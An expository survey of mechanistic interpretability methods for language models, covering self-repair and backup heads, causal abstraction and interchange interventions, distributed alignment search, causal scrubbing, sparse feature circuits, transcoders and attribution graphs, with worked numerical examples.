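Redundancy is a serious obstacle to tracing circuits because networks often compensate for the components researchers remove, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found such compensation between layers in Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traced part of it to the final normalization, which rescales the residual stream, so that removing one contribution can enlarge the others. Another part came from neurons in late layers that normally counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is removed. The paper concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause.

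*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides self-repair in Llama 3.1 8B into normalization, backup heads, and reduced copy suppression. In copy suppression, heads reduce the probability of the token the model is about to predict. Larger models repaired less of the damage when pruning affected many of the heads that retrieve information from the prompt.

Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component while the main components work. They tested whether standard scores could pick out the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single ablation scored 0.60, attribution patching 0.65 and EAP-IG 0.58.

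The paper's own method, conditional co-ablation, measures how much a head's ablation effect grows after the three name movers are removed. It scored 0.94, but removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage lowered the score to 0.40. A gradient method that also compared the intact and damaged networks reached 0.94, so gradients can find backups if researchers compute them in the damaged network as well.

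This comparison is biased towards conditional methods, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backup heads by removing the name movers and measuring again. A more independent test removed the name movers and froze the eight selected heads at their original outputs, so that they could not compensate. The margin for the right name fell by 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were frozen instead.

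Gong and colleagues also tested the method by using it to complete circuits of induction heads in eight other models. The selected heads did better than random ones in all eight, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. The method also requires researchers to already know which components to remove first.

### Measuring joint effects

Conditional co-ablation builds on the fact that removing a set S of components changes the ablation effect of a candidate u by exactly the sum of all interactions, of every order, between u and the members of S. If S contains three name movers, this sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Measuring u's effect before and after removing S gives the total but not the individual terms.

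Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured individual interactions in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They first patched each head in both directions to measure its interaction with everything else the corruption changed. Restoring one name mover raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.29, so its interaction, *I*, was about −2.3. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads showed the opposite pattern, with almost no effect when restored alone.

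The size of these interactions depended on the second prompt. The rankings of GPT-2 small's heads from the two directions had a correlation of 0.51 when the second prompt used three unrelated names, and 0.92 when it only swapped the two names. The choice of prompt can therefore hide interactions.

They then measured pairs of heads. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the earlier heads behaved like the AND unit, as expected of heads in a chain. The backup heads varied more. Removing the name movers raised one backup head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31, but barely changed the effects of three of the four heads that most resemble name movers. At least in this test, those three did not compensate for the name movers.

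Larger groups can interact strongly too. Removing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while removing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed. We could not have predicted this reversal from their effects in the intact model alone.

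Some researchers summarize the interactions instead of testing every group. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) combines pairwise interactions into one importance score for each head in GPT-2 and uses the scores to choose which heads to prune. These scores don't show which heads interact. Choosing heads at random also sometimes worked better when pruning 12% of heads or fewer.

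A negative interaction can also occur without a backup switching on. Suppose one component writes 1 to the output and a later one always subtracts 0.4 of whatever the first wrote. Removing the first lowers the output from 0.6 to 0, which is a smaller drop than the 1 it wrote. The interaction is 0.6 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.4, even though the second component follows the same rule throughout.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair usually works this way. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the verdict. They moved these neurons gradually from their values on one statement to their values on its opposite, and measured the contributions of 81 later units. Of these units, 68 changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a dormant backup would stay flat and then switch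 on. Of those 68, 52 counteracted the neurons' signal. Lines fitted to three points predicted the points between them with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

In the Mary and John task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern. Gong and colleagues found that backup heads respond more strongly as more name movers disappear, which is compatible with both accounts. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line, and their main experiments cover only true-or-false verdicts read from a single token.

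## Causal abstraction

A circuit shows which components matter and how they connect, but researchers still have to work out what the components compute. In causal abstraction, researchers first write down an algorithm that could produce the behaviour and state which parts of the network hold the algorithm's intermediate results. They then check whether changing those parts has the same effect as changing the corresponding results in the algorithm. This method treats an explanation as a claim that the network implements a particular algorithm, and an experiment can show that claim to be false.

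Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction*. They point out that we already have a complete causal account of any neural network, since we know every weight and can compute every activation. But nobody can understand an account that detailed. Their theory gives conditions under which a short algorithm is a faithful simplification of the full account.

The mathematics of causal abstraction comes from general research on causal models. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) traces it to a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, which used cholesterol as an example. Experiments seemed to show that raising total cholesterol could either increase or decrease the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines two kinds, HDL and LDL, which affect the heart differently, so the result depends on which of them changes. The same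 problem can arise when one variable summarizes many neurons. The summary works only if every way of setting the variable to a given value has the same effect on the output.

### Causal models and alignment maps

A causal model consists of a set of variables, the values each variable can take, and a function for each variable that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one or more of these functions, usually with a constant. Networks and algorithms both fit this definition. In a network, the variables are the activations and the functions come from the weights. An algorithm for adding three numbers could have the inputs x, y and z, an intermediate variable p = x + y, and the output p + z.

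An alignment map connects the two. It assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm, leaves the remaining neurons unassigned, and translates the activations of each group into a value of its variable. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω do the same for interventions. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

τ(state of the network after intervention i) = state of the algorithm after intervention ω(i)

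for every intervention i that ω translates.

This is much more demanding than giving the same answers. One of Geiger and colleagues' examples is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

output = ½(h₁ + h₂ + h₃)

For the inputs 3 and 2, the neurons have the values 1, 0 and 5, and the output is 3. Geiger and colleagues simplify the network by dropping h₃ as a separate variable, merging h₁ and h₂ into one, and then reducing that variable to a yes-or-no value that records whether x₁ is the larger number. The resulting algorithm returns x₁ for yes and x₂ for no, and it gives the same output as the network on every input.

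They present this algorithm as an abstraction of the network, but an intervention shows that the match is not exact. For the inputs 9 and 4, h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0. If we put these two values into the run on 3 and 2, the network returns ½(5 + 0 + 5) = 5. The algorithm's variable is "yes" for both pairs of inputs, so the algorithm still returns 3. The network uses the size of the difference between the inputs as well as its sign. An algorithm that stores d = |x₁ − x₂| and returns ½(d + x₁ + x₂) matches the network under this intervention.

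### Interchange interventions

Putting values from one run into another in this way, and making the matching change in the algorithm, is an interchange intervention. It needs two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the algorithm on the source and record the value of one intermediate variable.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set that variable to the recorded value. The result is the predicted output.
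3. Run the network on the source and record the activations aligned with the variable.
4. Run the network on the base with those activations patched in, and compare its output with the prediction.

Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), the source is (4, 5, 6), and the algorithm first computes p = x + y. In the source, p = 9, so using that value in the base run gives a predicted output of 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also return 12 after the corresponding intervention. Without the intervention, it returns 6 for the base and 15 for the source.

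The alignment map assigns the activations that the network produces on an input to the value that p has on that input, so researchers do not have to specify beforehand which activations stand for p = 9. The map fails if two inputs produce the same activations but have different values of p.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tests in which the network and the algorithm agree:

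IIA = average over pairs (b, s) of 1[N(b; h ← h(s)) = A(b; p ← p(s))]

Here N(b; h ← h(s)) is the network's output on the base input b when the aligned activations h take the values they have on the source input s. A(b; p ← p(s)) is the algorithm's output on b when p takes the value it has on s. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

The pair above is a poor choice because it can't show which sum the aligned neurons hold. If they held y + z, the network would return 1 + 11, which is also 12. If they held x + z, it would return 2 + 10, which is 12 again. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them adds 6. With the source (4, 6, 9), the network would return 13 if the neurons held x + y, 16 if they held y + z, and 15 if they held x + z. Ordinary inputs without interventions could never distinguish these algorithms,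 because all three always give the same sum.

Easy pairs of base and source inputs can also inflate the score. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and source are always the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, many interventions should leave the answer unchanged, so even a useless alignment map can score well above zero. IIA is also an average, so a score of 0.9 could come from occasional failures everywhere or constant failure on one kind of input.

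### Changing several variables at once

Researchers can take different variables from different sources to test how the variables combine. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) again. Take p from (4, 5, 6), where it is 9, and z from (7, 8, 9), where it is also 9. The table compares the algorithm p + z with another that multiplies p by z:

| Algorithm | Nothing replaced | p replaced | z replaced | Both replaced | I |
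|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p + z | 6 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| p × z | 9 | 27 | 27 | 81 | 36 |

The last column gives the interaction I between the two changes. The algorithm predicts this value before the experiment, whereas in patching and ablation experiments researchers measure an interaction and then have to explain it.

Geiger and colleagues use a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so neither pair determines the answer alone. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Changing only one result reverses the answer, and changing both leaves it the same. If we write 1 for "true" and for a matching pair, and 0 otherwise, then I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.

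Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to implement the algorithm and checked by computer that the interventions had the predicted results. In a language model, researchers can test only a sample of the possible combinations.

Joint interventions are also necessary if a network stores the same result twice, as it may when it has backup components. Replacing one copy could leave the output unchanged, which would look like evidence that the network doesn't implement the algorithm. The alignment map has to include both copies, and the intervention has to replace them together.

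### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks seldom use separate neurons for each variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that researchers found no grouping of neurons that matched the algorithm in a network trained on the task with pairs of shapes. Rotating the activation space of a hidden layer was enough to reveal a match. A rotation loses no information, because it describes the same activation vectors with new axes, each of which can run across many neurons.

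Interventions then replace coordinates along the new axes. For a single axis u of length 1, with activation vectors h_b from the base and h_s from the source, the patched vector is

h′ = h_b + (u·h_s − u·h_b)u

For example, let u = (1, 1)/√2, h_b = (3, 1) and h_s = (0, 2). Then u·h_b = 4/√2 and u·h_s = 2/√2, so

h′ = (3, 1) − (2/√2)(1, 1)/√2 = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

The new vector has the sum of the source's entries, 2, and the difference between the base's entries, also 2. Replacing whole neurons could not produce this vector. Replacing the first neuron gives (0, 1), and replacing the second gives (3, 2).

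Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation by gradient descent. Researchers choose a place in the network, such as one layer at one token position, and decide how many of the new axes to assign to each variable. For each base and source, they calculate the algorithm's output after the interchange intervention. They rotate the network's activations, replace the chosen coordinates, rotate back and run the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed, unlike in interchange intervention training, which adjusts them to fit the algorithm.

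A rotation can only find variables that the network stores along straight directions. But Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes which symbol it stands for and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. They knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although other work had found features in these models that need more than one dimension.

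### The price-tagging experiment

DAS becomes expensive in large models because nobody knows how many dimensions a variable needs. For a vector with 1,024 entries, a complete search would repeat the training for every number from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number together with the rotation. Each variable j gets the coordinates between two learned boundaries, bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁, through a mask whose kth entry is

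sigmoid((k − bⱼ)/β) × sigmoid((bⱼ₊₁ − k)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the mask is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 elsewhere. Lowering β during training makes the edges sharper. The researchers round every mask entry to 0 or 1 for the final test.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompt asked the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly. The table gives the highest IIA for each algorithm across the layers and token positions they tried, using the best of three training runs. The last column gives approximate scores for a random rotation.

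| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds together, as an interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

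The algorithms give different results when the base has bounds of $2 and $6 and a price of $1, and the source has bounds of $3 and $7 and a price of $8. The correct answer is no for both, because the base price is too low and the source price is too high. If we replace the result of the base's lower-bound check with the source's, the answer must become yes, because $1 is below the base's upper bound. Copying the source's answer could not produce this change. If we instead replace the base's midpoint or its whole interval with the source's, the answer must stay no.

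Both boundary algorithms scored far above a random rotation and at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. That accuracy is roughly the highest score one can expect, because the algorithms make no mistakes and so disagree with Alpaca when it does. The other two improved on a random rotation by only about 0.1. The two boundary algorithms are compatible, because the first is a less detailed version of the second and does not specify how the model checks the upper bound. Wu and colleagues used a single source for each intervention, so they did not test combinations of checks from two sources.

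The interventions worked well around layer 10 at tokens shortly after the price, and in later layers at the last token. They worked much worse at the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca completes the boundary checks near the price and later copies the results to the end of the prompt. In the runs that found an alignment, each variable took up only 5–10% of the dimensions.

The alignments also generalized to new settings. For the left boundary algorithm, a rotation learned with the bounds $5.49 and $8.49 reached an IIA of 0.94 on those bounds and 0.95 on $2.51 and $5.51. The alignment for both boundaries scored 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, and the same when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered incorrectly, IIA fell to 0.71, but its pattern across layers and positions still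 correlated with the original pattern at 0.84. The model may therefore carry out the same checks on these prompts and narrowly miss the right answer.

These tests on new prompts matter because the search is very flexible, with 16.8 million parameters in the rotation alone. When Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task, some alignments reached an IIA of 0.69. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.66. They also found directions that made the random model favour the words "dog" and "give". The random model's IIA dropped to 0 in all the robustness tests. The results on unfamiliar bounds and instructions are therefore better evidence for the boundary algorithms than the high scores on the original task.

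Wu and colleagues think an IIA of 1 would show that they had found a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A low score would not rule out such a structure, because the network might store a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, or use an algorithm that nobody has thought to test.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a related test called causal scrubbing in 2022. It also starts with an algorithm and an alignment map. Researchers then replace as much of the network's computation as possible while keeping everything that should matter according to the algorithm. If the algorithm and map are right, the network should perform as well as before.

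For the algorithm that adds x and y first, the test on the base (1, 2, 3) could go as follows:

1. Draw another input with the same output, 6, such as (0, 2, 4). The value z = 4 comes from this input.
2. In this input, x + y = 2. Draw a third input with the same value of x + y, such as (2, 0, 9), and use its x and y to compute the activations aligned with p.
3. For every connection that the explanation leaves out, use activations from randomly drawn inputs.
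4. Let the network compute its output from this mixture, and check that it is still 6.

Later layers might also use x by itself, reading it from the same activations as x + y. Step 2 has changed x from 0 to 2, so the output may then change and reveal the mistake. An interchange intervention on p might miss a similar error in another part of the network, because it intervenes only on the aligned neurons. Causal scrubbing is stricter in this respect because it intervenes on every connection in the network at once, which tests the claim that nothing outside the explanation matters.

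Causal scrubbing is weaker in another respect. Geiger and colleagues point out that it uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable. Researchers never change a variable in the algorithm and compare the predicted new output with the network's, so the right output in the example is always 6. Causal scrubbing therefore tests whether an explanation keeps enough information to preserve the behaviour, but not whether changing that information has the predicted effect, which interchange interventions do test.

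### One theory for several methods

Geiger and colleagues argue that most methods in mechanistic interpretability are special cases of causal abstraction. Activation patching is an interchange intervention on the network. Path patching is a nested version, in which a component takes the value it would have had under another intervention. Causal mediation analysis corresponds to a simple model in which the input affects the output through a mediator. If the mediator carries the whole effect, this model needs no direct arrow from input to output.

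The theory also shows how little some tests establish. Geiger and colleagues need only three variables to describe a circuit experiment: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the connections outside the circuit have been ablated. The circuit passes if the behaviour persists when those connections are ablated. Because no variable represents what any of the heads compute, passing does not show, for example, that some heads in the Mary and John circuit detect repeated names. Showing that requires separate experiments on those heads.

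In this theory, sparse autoencoders are another way to change variables. Unlike DAS, which looks for axes that match a given algorithm, a sparse autoencoder learns its features without one, so researchers have to match the features to an algorithm's variables afterwards. The change of variables would be exact only if the autoencoder reconstructed every activation vector perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues treat sparse autoencoders as approximations.

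They also propose a formal requirement for the parts of an explanation. Interventions on two different parts must give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same part must override the first. Individual neurons, attention heads and perpendicular directions meet this requirement, but overlapping directions may not. Let u and v be two feature directions of length 1 with u·v = 0.6, and start from an activation of zero. Setting the readout along u to 1 and then the readout along v to 1 gives the vector u + 0.4v, whose readout along u is 1.24. In the opposite order, the readout along u is 1. Any network that relies on superposition has this problem, because a space with d dimensions has only d perpendicular directions. DAS can still isolate the few variables of one algorithm, but no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

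Zhang considers the theory still incomplete and thinks it mainly formalizes methods that researchers already use. Its central claim also depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the task with two pairs in which one unit checks the first pair and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No unit holds the result of the second check, but comparing the two units recovers it, so a flexible enough map makes the circuit an implementation of the algorithm that checks each pair separately. Most research on language models allows only linear maps, a convenient restriction that may not be the right one.

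All of these tests require an algorithm and a set of base and source inputs for which the algorithm predicts the output after each intervention. This is easy for sums and price ranges but much harder for a behaviour such as summarizing an article, because nobody can write an algorithm precise enough to predict the new summary when one intermediate result changes.

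## Causal graphs of learned features

Causal abstraction requires researchers to propose an algorithm before they can test it. Researchers without one can look for a circuit whose components are clear enough to suggest it. Attention heads and neurons are poorly suited to this because most have several unrelated functions. A connection between two heads does not show which of their functions it serves, and ablating a head removes all of its functions at once. The methods below therefore identify connections between learned features.

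### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They kept whatever an autoencoder failed to reconstruct as a separate error term, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance. The features and the error together equal the original activation exactly, so they could treat both as nodes in the model's own computation.

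They then looked for the nodes that affect a chosen output, such as the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is" for the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers". They estimated each node's effect with integrated gradients, because plain attribution patching underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Nodes and edges with effects above a threshold formed the circuit.

In four types of sentence that require subject-verb agreement, a feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. The comparison is biased towards features, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Performance dropped severely when Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes. They also left the first layers intact in this test,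 since many components there respond to specific words.

A circuit small enough to read captured much less of the model's behavior. For sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", the annotated circuit had 86 nodes. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the inserted clause and carry the subject's number to the end of it. Together these features form a plausible algorithm, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21 on a scale where the full model scores 1.

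The most practical experiment removed features that a classifier should not use. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. With a method they called SHIFT, they found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier, looked at the text that activated each feature, and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50 is chance.

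| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Choosing features by human judgement worked better than choosing neurons using labels that SHIFT did not use. This is good evidence that features are more useful units than neurons, at least in one small model with an easily recognised bias. It is weaker evidence that the graph is useful, because SHIFT uses the list of features but not the edges between them.

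### Reading connections through an MLP layer

The edges are harder to interpret when an MLP layer lies between two features. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two earlier features, and a later feature's strength equals the neuron's output. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, raising x₁ by 1 raises the later feature by 1, but if x₂ = 5, the same change has no effect. A connection measured on one prompt may therefore be absent on another. Real features usually depend on many neurons, each with its own threshold.

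Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid the neurons by replacing the layer. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines its strength zᵢ on the current input, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to zᵢ. A later feature j reads that stream through its own encoder vector. If we leave normalization aside, the direct contribution of i to the input of j is

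zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only zᵢ, the strength of feature i, depends on the prompt. For example, if dᵢ = (1, 2) and eⱼ = (2, 1), the fixed product is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. Feature i then contributes 12 to feature j when its strength is 3, and 2 when its strength is 0.5.

If feature i is active at an earlier token, an attention head has to carry the feature's output to the current token. The contribution is then zᵢ × α × (eⱼ · Wdᵢ), where α is the head's attention to the earlier token and W is the matrix the head applies to what it copies. If W swaps the two entries of a vector and α = 0.4, then Wdᵢ = (2, 1), its dot product with eⱼ is 5, and the contribution is 3 × 0.4 × 5 = 6. Of these quantities, only zᵢ and α vary between prompts.

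The fixed products can show what a feature does without any example text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of one feature in GPT-2 small by the embedding of every token. The highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to mostly Polish surnames. Transcoder features seemed no harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features.

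A connection with a large fixed product may still never matter, because two features can overlap by chance in the crowded residual stream but never be active together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of connections against about 150 million tokens and found many unused ones even among the largest positive products. They therefore multiplied each product by the average strength of the earlier feature when the later one is active, which removes pairs that never occur together. This also hides inhibition, since a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

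### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, extended transcoders to whole models. Their cross-layer transcoder has features that read the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If aᵏ contains the feature strengths at layer k, the reconstructed MLP output at layer l is

ŷˡ = D¹ˡa¹ + D²ˡa² + … + Dˡˡaˡ

where Dᵏˡ contains the vectors that features at layer k write to layer l. This shortens the graph when several layers repeat or amplify the same information. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

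They trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, with up to 30 million. They build an attribution graph for one prompt as follows:

1. They replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder. The result is called the replacement model.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction. They add these differences to the replacement as constants, the error nodes.
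3. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalization factors at their values from the original run. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own activation functions.
4. They compute an edge from each active feature, input token and error node to every later feature and output token that it reaches. The edge equals the source's strength times the sum of all its direct routes, through the stream or through frozen attention.
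5. They remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

Step 2 makes the replacement model give exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so their agreement is not evidence that the two work the same way.

In step 5, they take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to sum to 1. If the output has edges of 3 from feature A and −1 from feature B, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.25. If half of A's input comes from C, C has an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 through A. A node's total influence is the sum over all its routes to the output. The default settings keep the nodes that make up about 80% of the influence, which cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges roughly 500-fold. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

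### An addition problem

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several parallel paths. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, one of them at roughly 92. Together, the paths produce the answer 95.

The feature for the combination of 6 and 9 is necessary because a single feature cannot recognise a sum directly. The input to a feature is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so its interaction I is zero. If h(x, y) is this input, then

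h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If its threshold is zero, a feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that detects particular combinations.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment is evidence for two partly separate paths, but the graph did not predict the exact answer.

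### How much the graphs capture

Without error nodes or frozen attention, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the 50% figure does not apply to ordinary text. Reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% in the 18-layer model, with 88 active features per token, and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 235.

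Two other scores measure how much of a graph passes through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit for each node whose inputs come from features or tokens. The replacement score counts only influence that can be followed all the way back to the prompt. In one example from the 18-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Pruning reduces this coverage. For an acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

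Error nodes can also hide the whole explanation. In the graph for a malware request disguised with misspellings and odd capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors. The graph contained features related to refusal but did not show what had activated them. Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies the method to nine behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports that graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so its case studies are successes selected from a larger number of attempts.

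Anthropic has released the tools as open source, and *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues present replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

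### Adding attention

Graphs built with frozen attention patterns omit some of the most important interactions. When the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traces the word to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it also followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

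They suggested filling this gap by splitting the attention score into terms for pairs of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's. This is possible because the score is the product of a query and a key. Each term is the strength of the first feature times the strength of the second times a fixed product of weights. Suppose a feature for "the current word is Aunt" has strength 2, a feature at "Sally" for "the previous word was Aunt" has strength 3, and the fixed product is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 to the attention score. If either feature is absent, the pair adds nothing, so I = 3 and the whole contribution is an interaction.

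*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., 2025) developed this idea and used such pairs to explain attention scores within attribution graphs. The number of feature pairs grows quickly with the number of active features. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. The pairs for a single head can also be misleading if several heads perform one function together.

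### Whether the replacement works like the original

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output while computing it differently. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that a transcoder is much wider than the layer it replaces and often has different nonlinear functions, so it can represent computations that the layer cannot. Cross-layer features can also hide interactions between layers. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers. The cross-layer graph omits this reinforcement, which would be a mistake if it occurs in the original model.

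Ameisen and colleagues accept that the replacement model is not guaranteed to use the same method as the original model. They hope that training it on varied text to reproduce every layer's output, not only the final answer, makes a different method less likely. They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model.

These tests are weaker than they may seem. A direct edge from A to B is almost certain to pass, because the experiments keep attention frozen, so the edge and the experiment measure nearly the same linear effect. It is more informative to test whether suppressing A also reduces a later feature C that depends on B. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first feature changed the second. This is good evidence for the general pattern of influence.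 But researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal strength to change the output, and they usually reported the layer range with the largest effect.

They also made the same change in the replacement and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The agreement became much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

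### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries often divide one general feature into several narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The general feature might then represent, for example, American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

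Bushnaq and colleagues tested this in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. When they increased the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 features to 32,000, the number of features in use rose almost in proportion. A comparison of the feature directions indicated that the larger dictionaries were splitting old features rather than finding more of the model's real ones. Splitting matters because, in the extreme case they describe, a transcoder with one feature for every training example could reproduce the data perfectly and reveal nothing about how the model generalises. Independent replication would be valuable because Bushnaq and colleagues propose parameter decomposition as an alternative to transcoders.

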